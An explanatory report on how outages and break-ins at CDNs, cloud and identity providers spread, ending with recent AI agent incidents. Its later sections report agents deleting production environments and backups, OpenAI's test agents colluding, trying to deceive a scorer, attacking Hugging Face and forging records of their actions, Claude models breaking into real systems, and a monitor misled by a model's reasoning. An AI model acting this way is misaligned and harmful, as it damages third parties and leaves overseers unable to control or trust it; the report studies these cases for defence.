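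Fastly's monitoring detected the problem within a minute, and engineers identified the customer setting that triggered it after 40 minutes. Rockwell, in *Summary of June 8 outage*, reports that 95 percent of the network was working normally within 49 minutes. But his timeline shows that services only began to recover at that point, and that most were back 24 minutes later.

Azure Front Door is an exception, because Microsoft did check the settings and release them in stages. On 29 October 2025, a series of customer changes, processed by two versions of the control plane, produced settings that the servers couldn't handle. The servers loaded the settings and passed their health checks, but crashed later while clearing old settings from memory. For example, if a release had five stages of two minutes each and the crash came after 15 minutes, the settings would pass every stage and reach every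 server five minutes before the first crash.

The system had also saved the bad settings as its "last known good" copy, which automatic recovery would normally restore. Servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. The disruption lasted eight hours and 20 minutes, from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC, according to a notice on IsDown's *Information* (2025). It also hit Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and the website for managing Azure (InfoQ, 2025). Monitoring from outside, ThousandEyes (2025) saw servers refuse connections without slowing down first, which suggested a bad setting rather than overload.

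Twenty days earlier, the same protection system had stopped a different set of bad settings. Engineers then bypassed it during a manual clean-up, and the settings spread, reducing availability by about 6 percent in Europe and 16 percent in Africa.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' own computers. It is not a CDN, but it also sends out updates quickly, in its case new detection data to keep up with attackers. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows machines worldwide (CRN, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2024*, 2024). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. By CrowdStrike's account, the update made the security software look for a 21st value when it had received only 20. The company's checking program let the update through because it was also written as if there would be 21.

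CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A CDN, by contrast, can send a good file to its own servers if they can still receive it.

### Valid instructions with no limit on their reach

In all six outages, a computer accepted an instruction that looked valid, and the effects went far beyond what anyone intended. The six include three at Cloudflare, partly because it publishes unusually detailed reports. Other CDNs still have failures. Fastly had errors in many regions for 76 minutes on 16 April 2026, according to Pingoru's *CDN Global Performance Impact* (2026).

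| Outage | Instruction | Why no check stopped it | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly, June 2021 | A customer's valid setting | Testing had missed a bug | 85% of the network | About 49 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | New detection data | The checking program had the same wrong assumption | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Customers' settings | Servers crashed after the health checks | All customers' applications had problems | 8 hours 20 minutes |
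| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A list of bot features | Nothing compared its length with the limit before sending it | Most core traffic | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Turning off a test tool | The settings system had no gradual release | 28% of traffic | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A request for blocks to delete | Nothing limited the number of deletions | A quarter of customers' address blocks | About 5 hours |

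A check on size would have prevented or limited two of these outages. A program could have checked that the November file had no more than 200 features before sending it. In February, a limit on deletions could have stopped the job after the first few dozen blocks. Neither check requires understanding why the instruction was wrong.

The Fastly outage and Cloudflare's December outage each began with one ordinary change, so the danger could not have been judged from the size of the change. Trying each change on a few servers first would probably have exposed the fault, since errors appeared almost immediately. Preventing the Azure outage would have required a longer wait between rollout stages, and it is hard to know in advance how long to wait.

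Updates meant to be released gradually can also end up running close together. In September 2026, Microsoft had paused updates to some of Azure's network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to its cloud. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time and overloaded the control plane. Each update was routine, but Microsoft had not limited how many could resume together.

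Delivery speed matters most when every other check has failed. Cloudflare's February job was as badly wrong as any instruction in the table, but it ran slowly enough for people to interrupt it. On 22 January 2026, another automated error at Cloudflare sent incorrect routing information to other networks, but from only one router, in Miami.

### What an agent would and would not need

None of the companies attributed these outages to an AI agent. An agent could cause a similar one if it had permission to change a setting that spreads automatically and there was a hidden defect or a missing limit somewhere along the way. It would not need to break into anything, write any code or have access to customers' traffic.

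An agent with control over a database's permissions, which may look harmless, could have repeated the November mistake without any control over the CDN itself. If it had checked its work afterwards, it would have found that the new permissions were correct. The first websites failed at least 15 minutes later, and the failure was in a system the agent might not have been able to see. To know what an agent can break, a provider therefore has to trace which programs use the agent's output and where those programs send their own output.

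An agent could cause an outage without working for the provider. An ordinary customer account was enough to trigger the one at Fastly, so an agent that manages one company's website could disrupt thousands of others. The provider can't rely on its customers to supervise their agents well, and it can't test every combination of settings they might choose. Just 20 on/off settings have more than a million combinations.

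More changes would also trigger hidden defects more often, even if no two changes overlapped. Suppose one change in 100,000 triggers a serious defect. A provider whose staff and customers make 100 changes a day would trigger one about every three years, but at 10,000 changes a day it would trigger one about every ten days. The increase would probably be smaller than this, because many changes repeat ones that have worked before. It would be larger if agents often tried combinations that people rarely use, as Cloudflare's engineers did in December when they used the emergency switch on a new kind of rule.

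An intruder's agent would find most of these outages hard to repeat deliberately, because it would have to discover the defect first. Repeating the February outage would not require a defect, because withdrawing address blocks is a normal function. The agent would only need an account with permission to withdraw every customer's blocks. The damage would depend mainly on how many blocks it could withdraw before someone noticed. Cloudflare took 50 minutes to stop the February job, which was not designed to avoid detection.

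During the November login failure, customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, but programs with API tokens still could. An agent with such a token could have kept changing a company's settings while the staff responsible for it could not log in to stop it.

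## When an identity provider fails or is broken into

Programs with API tokens could work without Cloudflare's broken login page because signing in and using a service are separate steps. These steps are also separate for services that use an outside identity provider.

Suppose a bank employee opens a payroll website that another company runs. The website sends the employee's browser to the bank's identity provider, where the employee enters a password and perhaps confirms the login on a phone. The provider creates a token that identifies the employee, the service the token is for and when it expires, and signs it with a private key. The website checks the signature with the matching public key, which the provider publishes and which can't be used to create signatures. If the signature is valid and the token has not expired, the website lets the employee in without seeing the password.

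The website usually keeps a copy of the public key, so it can check tokens without contacting the provider each time, and people who are already signed in can often stay signed in during an outage. If sessions last eight hours and start at evenly spread times, a two-hour outage locks out about a quarter of those already signed in, plus everyone who tries to sign in.

A stolen signing key lets an intruder create valid tokens in any employee's name without causing an outage. Passwords and phone confirmations offer no protection, because the intruder never goes through the provider's checks. An intruder who gains administrator rights at the provider can have similar power.

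### When sign-in stops

On 15 March 2021, the mistaken removal of a signing key locked people out of many Microsoft products and other companies' applications. Microsoft's identity provider for organisations, then called Azure Active Directory and now Entra ID, replaces its signing keys regularly, and an automated system removes the old ones. According to Microsoft's root-cause analysis, *Preliminary RCA* (2021), engineers had marked one key to be kept longer than usual during a migration between clouds. A bug made the system ignore the mark, and at about 19:00 UTC it removed the key from the published list.

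Applications downloaded the new list and stopped accepting tokens signed with the missing key. This could be worse than an outage that only stops the provider from issuing tokens, because it could also affect people whose tokens had not expired.

Microsoft was already building a backup sign-in system, but it did not help because applications still needed the faulty list to check the tokens it could issue. After an outage in September 2020, Microsoft was also adding safeguards to the way it releases changes. The safeguards for adding a key were finished, but those for removing one were not due until mid-2021.

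Engineers restored the list at 21:05, but each application recovered only after replacing its stored copy. Some of Microsoft's storage systems had trouble until 09:25 the next morning. The data company Snowflake recorded in *Multiple AZURE Regions* (2021) that customers who connected through Active Directory had problems from 19:15 to 10:43 UTC the next day, about seven times as long as Microsoft took to restore the list.

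The closest recent case was a fault at Microsoft that began at 15:08 UTC on 31 August 2026. Microsoft traced it to a central authentication configuration that several Microsoft 365 services share, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outlook Down Again?* (2026). The fault affected Exchange Online, Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the website where administrators manage these services (Inside IT, *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten*, 2026).

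Many of the symptoms did not look like sign-in problems. Emails arrived late or not at all, mailbox searches failed, and some users could not create print jobs, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Is Microsoft Outlook, OneDrive, and more down for you?* One authentication fault probably broke so many functions because services also have to prove their identity to each other.

Email began to recover that evening, but complaints rose again on 2 September. Microsoft said that day that availability was above 99 percent and that the vast majority of affected users should have no further trouble. It described a misconfiguration in how it had deployed authentication components. That could include an expired certificate, and Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) included a reader's error message about one, but a single message can't confirm the cause. Microsoft located the problem in Exchange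 Online's infrastructure, so Entra as a whole probably didn't fail.

### When an intruder can pass as a user

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, linked the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The review counted victims at 22 organisations, along with 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

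Microsoft had intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its systems let the key open organisations' accounts too. The Board concluded that the group could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access. Its security team had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence, so it could not fully reconstruct what the intruder had done.

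At first Microsoft assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over devices. It discovered that the tokens were forged only ten days after the State Department's report, and meanwhile the group opened six more State Department accounts. British investigators, following Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant.

When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft suspects a link to a break-in on its corporate network in 2021, so the theft may have gone unnoticed for about two years. In September 2023, Microsoft said the group had probably found the key in a file saved when a signing system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024.

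Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. The Board does not name the outage. It may not have been the March 2021 outage, because the Board describes a manual process and the removal that March was automated. In either case, Microsoft avoided the risk of another outage by leaving old keys in use, which made an undetected break-in more dangerous.

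After the discovery, Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. The group almost immediately started trying to trick users into giving it access, which suggests that the key no longer worked. The Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It recommended that cloud companies replace keys automatically and often, limit how many customers one key covers, and provide security logs at no extra charge.

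In the same year, an intruder broke into Okta's support system and took session tokens rather than a signing key. Customers who need technical help sometimes send Okta a recording of their browser's traffic, and some of these recordings contained tokens that still worked. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, reported that the intruder had access to files from 134 customers, less than 1 percent of the total, between 28 September and 17 October, and used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them. In November, Okta added that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system.

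Customers found this intrusion too. 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and BeyondTrust on 2 October. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for two weeks because they were checking the log entries created when someone opens a file from a support case. The intruder had opened the files from a separate list, which created a different kind of entry. The investigators found the misused account on 16 October, after BeyondTrust gave them a network address to search for. 1Password and BeyondTrust both sell security products, so a less expert customer might not have noticed anything.

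Okta disabled the account, added monitoring and revoked the tokens. It also offered customers a setting that makes administrators sign in again when their network location changes, so that a stolen token is less useful elsewhere.

A flaw in Entra, CVE-2025-55241, could have reached even further than the stolen key. The Dutch security researcher Dirk-Jan Mollema found that he could impersonate any user, including the most powerful administrators, at any organisation that used Entra, according to The Stack (2025). He reported it to Microsoft on 14 July 2025. Microsoft released a fix worldwide within three days, added further protection on 6 August and published a notice on 4 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

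Microsoft's *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* told customers they did not need to do anything. They could have done little beforehand either, because the flaw involved a type of token that Microsoft's own services used to communicate with each other, and these tokens bypassed the access restrictions customers had set.

Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw, but its logs may not have captured every kind of abuse. Entra kept no log when its services obtained or used these tokens. By Mollema's account, an intruder could have read information about an organisation's users without leaving any trace in that organisation's logs. Some of the services that accepted the tokens did keep logs, so Microsoft could have found some kinds of abuse.

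| Incident | Possible reach | Known victims | Time before discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Almost any Exchange Online account | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | One month from first known use, perhaps two years from the theft | The State Department |
| Okta support system, 2023 | Files that customers had sent to support | 134 customers, five with hijacked sessions | One day until a customer's report, 18 days until Okta found the account | 1Password and BeyondTrust |
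| Entra flaw, 2025 | Every organisation on Entra | None known | Unknown | An outside researcher |

### Exposure instead of service-hours

The service-hours formula gives zero for all three incidents. A better first estimate is exposure, the number of organisations that would accept the intruder's tokens multiplied by the number of days until someone revokes them.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have one service that depends on the same identity provider. An intruder steals the provider's signing key and uses it for 40 days, roughly the time between the first known access and the key's revocation in the 2023 Microsoft breach.

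| Event | Service-hours lost | Organisation-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is down for three hours | 3,000 | 0 |
| An intruder uses a key for all customers for 40 days | 0 | 40,000 |
| The provider revokes that key after five days | 0 | 5,000 |
| An intruder uses one customer's key for 40 days | 0 | 40 |

Faster detection reduces the exposure by a factor of eight, and giving each customer its own key reduces it by a factor of 1,000. Separate keys don't help if the intruder can steal them all at once, for example because the provider stores them in the same place.

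Exposure measures what an intruder could have reached, which may be much more than they took. In 2023, the key could open accounts at a vast number of organisations, but the known victims included only 22 of them. Harm also grows unevenly over time, since an intruder may copy years of email on the first day and find only a few new messages on each later day. But revoking the key may not end the exposure if the intruder has used it to create other accounts.

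The longer a break-in goes undetected, the less investigators may also be able to learn about it, because providers delete old logs. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days and discovers a break-in after 40, it has no logs from the first ten days. The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft may have started earlier than the official date, and the company's standard 30-day logs are one reason investigators can't be sure. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

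A backup identity provider protects well against outages but can make a break-in more likely. Suppose a bank accepts tokens from two providers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of a break-in that would let an intruder into the bank. The bank's annual risk is then 1.99 percent, almost twice the risk with one provider, because an intruder needs to break into only one of them. The bank might still want the backup, but it could leave the second provider switched off until an emergency or limit it to a few accounts.

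### Tokens for programs and AI agents

The intruder at Okta used a service account, which belongs to a program or system rather than a person. An employee had saved the account's username and password in a personal Google account, and the intruder probably got them there. Service accounts attract intruders because a program cannot confirm a sign-in on a phone, so the password or key is often enough to get in.

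No reliable worldwide count of these credentials exists. CyberArk, which sells identity security software, reported in 2025 that machine identities outnumbered human ones by more than 80 to one at the organisations it surveyed. Such ratios depend on whether a company counts devices and certificates as well as programs, and they don't show how many of the identities belong to AI agents. Agents can add credentials quickly. If 1,000 employees each use three agents, and each agent connects to four services with a separate credential for each, the company has 12,000 agent credentials.

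Tokens and keys vary widely in how long they last. An ordinary Entra access token lasts about an hour, and the internal tokens in the 2025 flaw lasted 24 hours. Long-term keys for programs on AWS and Google Cloud stay valid by default until someone disables or deletes them, so a company may still have working keys for an agent it stopped using years ago.

Disabling an agent's account prevents it from getting new tokens, but doesn't necessarily cancel the ones it already has. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting them until they expire. With eight-hour tokens, a disabled agent could continue for up to eight hours, or four on average. At one action a second, it would take 14,400 actions in four hours. With one-hour tokens, the average falls to half an hour and 1,800 actions.

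However, short token lifetimes make outages worse. A two-hour outage locks out a quarter of users with eight-hour sessions, but everyone whose token lasts an hour. Short lifetimes still seem better for most agents, because a two-hour pause usually does less harm than being unable to stop an agent that is deleting files. An agent that keeps a hospital's systems running might be an exception.

Removing the signing key cancels every token it has signed, including those of legitimate users. Removing it is justified if an intruder has the key, but it's a poor way to stop one agent, because it would cause an outage like the one in March 2021.

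A provider can also record every token it issues and check each one against the record when someone uses it. This lets the provider cancel a single token immediately and reject forged tokens, which are not in the record. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google uses this method as much as possible. However, the method doesn't work for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's sign-in, and existing sessions may fail if the record becomes unavailable.

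An agent with enough permission can also make revocation harder by creating new accounts or keys, which may keep working after an administrator disables the original account. The Board recommends that providers link all tokens from the same sign-in and show those links in customers' logs. This would help an administrator find related tokens, but it might not reveal a separate long-term key. An agent should have its own identity, because if it uses an employee's token, the logs may not show which of them did what, and stopping the agent may lock out the employee.

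An authorised agent could also cause an identity outage by mistake. Removing old keys is routine work that a company might give to an agent, and deleting one key too early caused the March 2021 outage. An agent that has learned to avoid outages might make the opposite mistake and keep old keys in use, as Microsoft's staff did.

### Whether identity belongs first

A break-in at an identity provider can reach the other layers. If a bank's engineers use it to sign in to their cloud, CDN and DNS accounts, an intruder who can impersonate them can change the settings of those accounts. Outsiders found all three of the problems behind the 2023 and 2025 incidents, which suggests that providers are not good at noticing such problems themselves. TechSpot's *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants* quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who called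 the Entra flaw "the most impactful vulnerability you can find in an identity provider". He was comparing it with other identity flaws, not with a break-in at a CDN or a cloud company.

The case for putting identity first is much weaker for outages. Microsoft reported that the long Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 began with a defect in gateway servers. The sign-in errors at AWS and Cloudflare in 2025 followed failures in other systems. Improving the identity provider alone would not have prevented any of these incidents.

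The known damage from the identity break-ins is also far less than they could have caused. This may be partly because spies choose a few valuable targets and try to stay hidden, so an intruder who wanted to cause destruction might do much more harm with the same access. We can't tell from three well-known cases whether break-ins are more common at identity providers than at DNS companies or CDNs. A CDN that decrypts traffic can see passwords and session tokens, so a break-in there could also let an intruder impersonate many users.

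A bank or government department with sensitive records probably has enough reason to protect its identity systems against break-ins first, because a break-in there could reach many other systems and is hard to detect. An emergency service that mainly needs to keep a public information page online, which visitors can read without signing in, would probably gain more from a second DNS provider.

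## What AI agents have broken and broken into so far

AI agents have so far caused much smaller outages than people and ordinary software have, but their break-ins are more worrying than the outages. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

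### Two mistakes by authorised agents

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, the tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), which summarises the coverage, the interruption lasted about 13 hours and the region was in mainland China.

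Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". Someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions a person or program works under), and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false".

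The two accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If the newspaper is right, an agent chose a drastic repair and could carry it out because its role had too many permissions. With fewer permissions, the deletion would have failed no matter who tried it. Amazon seems to agree that access was the problem, since one of the safeguards it added was mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use.

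The mistake affected one service in one region, out of 7,800 such combinations if AWS runs 200 services in each of its 39 regions. This small reach doesn't show that the agent was careful, because the same mistake under a role that covered DynamoDB in Northern Virginia might have caused an outage like the one in October 2025.

Four months later, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also deleted all the backups of its storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described it on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working on a staging environment,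 a copy of the system for testing changes, but it used an API token with much broader permissions.

Accounts of this incident conflict. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to Friday 25 April, but that day was a Saturday, and Crane's post of 25 April puts the deletion on the previous afternoon. According to the same article, fully reconstructing the data was expected to take weeks. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that, according to both Crane and Railway, the data had been restored after 30 hours of disruption. Some articles credit Railway's chief executive with restoring data within an hour, which can also be true if the hour is counted from when he got involved.

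PocketOS lost its backups along with the original data, as some OVHcloud customers did in the 2021 fire. PocketOS's host was still able to recover the data, but customers can't count on that.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may give a different one if asked differently. It is better evidence that written rules are not enough, since the agent had the rules and still deleted the database.

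### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest known break-in by AI agents began with a test in which some tasks were impossible. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to reconstruct what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

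OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other through a shared internal system. In five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. Many therefore tried to deceive that check, and some looked for information about it at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

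Hundreds of agents attacked another company to learn about a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and moving further into its systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Those agents joined even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

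The agents also used a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They got in through a weakness on the customer's side and did not compromise Modal itself. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator rights over the store from which agents install software. OpenAI says they compromised more of its systems after 13 July.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Commercial models might therefore behave differently, though METR lists the released model GPT-5.6 Sol among those in the experiments.

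OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which left out how much of Hugging Face the agents compromised and whether they attacked anyone else. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read most of them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false records that the agents being investigated had created by making one action look like another. The false records METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger ones. Investigators of a provider outage could face the same problem if an agent can alter the logs of its own work.

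### Claude models in real systems

After the Hugging Face incident became public, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three break-ins. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four happened during capture-the-flag tests, which work much like ExploitGym. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In its September assessment, Anthropic counts seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

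| Model | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software store. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
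| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task |

The PyPI case is the most relevant to concentration, because most Python software comes from there. Only 15 systems installed this package, but so many programmers use PyPI that it is a shared supplier, like a large DNS company.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. It now calls the behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness. When its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model stopped during its incident, but that may have been luck, because it usually continued when the researchers reran it from the same point. However, Anthropic also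 thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

Agents cannot always be isolated, because those that run cloud services need network access. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

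Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. That lower rate would still be far too high for an agent with administrator rights, but the simulation was designed to provoke the behaviour, unlike ordinary work.

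Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning. A provider that uses one AI model to supervise another should therefore give the supervising model independent evidence of the agent's actions.

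### The UK institute's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute deliberately tests how well models can break into networks, which accidental break-ins don't show. Its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help.

The Last Ones, an early cyber range, simulates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model did better and also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

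The institute then spent five months building the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
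|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, since a true rate of 78 percent would produce such a run only about one time in 20. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

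Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. At a real provider, staff could have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours and stopped it.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a 100 percent success rate in simulated network attacks but only 52 percent in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra seems to be better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into networks but not much better at staying hidden. Irregular also ran the test environment in which Anthropic's incidents took place.

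Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which requires a model either to build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real systems or to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. The AI Security Institute thinks its results support that rating for both models. The disagreement may be about what "hardened" means, because Zero Energy followed many good practices but not all. Neither test included anything as large or as closely watched as a major CDN.

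### How agents compare with people

*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate at a larger scale. The incidents and tests of 2026 are mostly consistent with this, but how much difference AI makes depends on the task.

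Agents can already match or beat professionals for speed. People need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours for a much harder network. The nine seconds at PocketOS are weaker evidence, because a person could have sent the same request as quickly. But a person might have paused first, and nobody had time to intervene after the agent sent the request.

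Agents are also cheap. A professional charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for The Last Ones, about 12 times the median cost of solving Zero Energy. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour by the institute's figures, so GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than GPT-6 Astra mainly because it finished sooner. Investigating an incident can cost much more than causing one. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI in six days at OpenAI.

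The number of copies is probably the biggest difference. Few criminal groups could assemble 700 skilled intruders overnight, but OpenAI's agents did it by accident. If a provider's defences stop 95 percent of attempts, twenty independent attempts would still have a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and at $168 each they would cost $3,360. The consulting firm Booz Allen claims that its countermeasures cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Booz Allen sells such defences, so an independent test would be more convincing.

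In practice, attempts by copies of one model are not independent, because a defence that stops one copy may well stop the others. Each failure also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same wrong company, although they worked separately. The agents at Hugging Face shared a false belief about the scorer, but this is less clear evidence because they were reading each other's messages and could have picked it up that way. For a provider with many agents, agents copying each other's mistakes may be worse than a shared flaw, because one agent's mistaken conclusion can become an instruction to hundreds of others within hours. People also share and copy mistakes, but a team of 500 engineers would probably include more than a few who refused to attack another company.

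Agents are persistent within a task, and the longest of Anthropic's runs included 34 hours of active work. Some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But much of the activity at Hugging Face ended when a large batch of runs stopped on 12 July. Human intruders can wait much longer. The group that used Microsoft's signing key in 2023 may have held it for two years. An agent could wait that long if someone kept restarting it, so its persistence depends partly on whoever pays to run it.

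### No known takeover of a major provider

No AI agent is publicly known to have disabled or taken over a major CDN, DNS, cloud or identity provider. The closest cases are the Cost Explorer interruption, which involved one AWS service in one region, and the break-in at a Modal customer, which did not compromise Modal.

The public record of these incidents could be incomplete. Companies have little reason to volunteer that an agent caused an outage, and they may not be able to tell from their logs. OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack while it was happening, and a provider might take longer to notice a less conspicuous one.

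The past is also a poor guide because the most capable models are new. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra had been public for about two weeks when the institute published its results. In September 2026, Martin noted that attacks had not yet risen in line with the record number of software fixes. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. Ordinary security work is therefore still worthwhile, but organisations have less time to do it.

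The smaller cases show that an agent may use any permission it has, including permissions it doesn't need for its task. At PocketOS, the agent's token could delete a company's only copies of its data, and the agent deleted them. A provider should assume that the same could happen with a role that reaches its whole network. One customer's ordinary setting set off the Fastly outage, so an agent wouldn't need to be more capable to cause a large outage through a small mistake.

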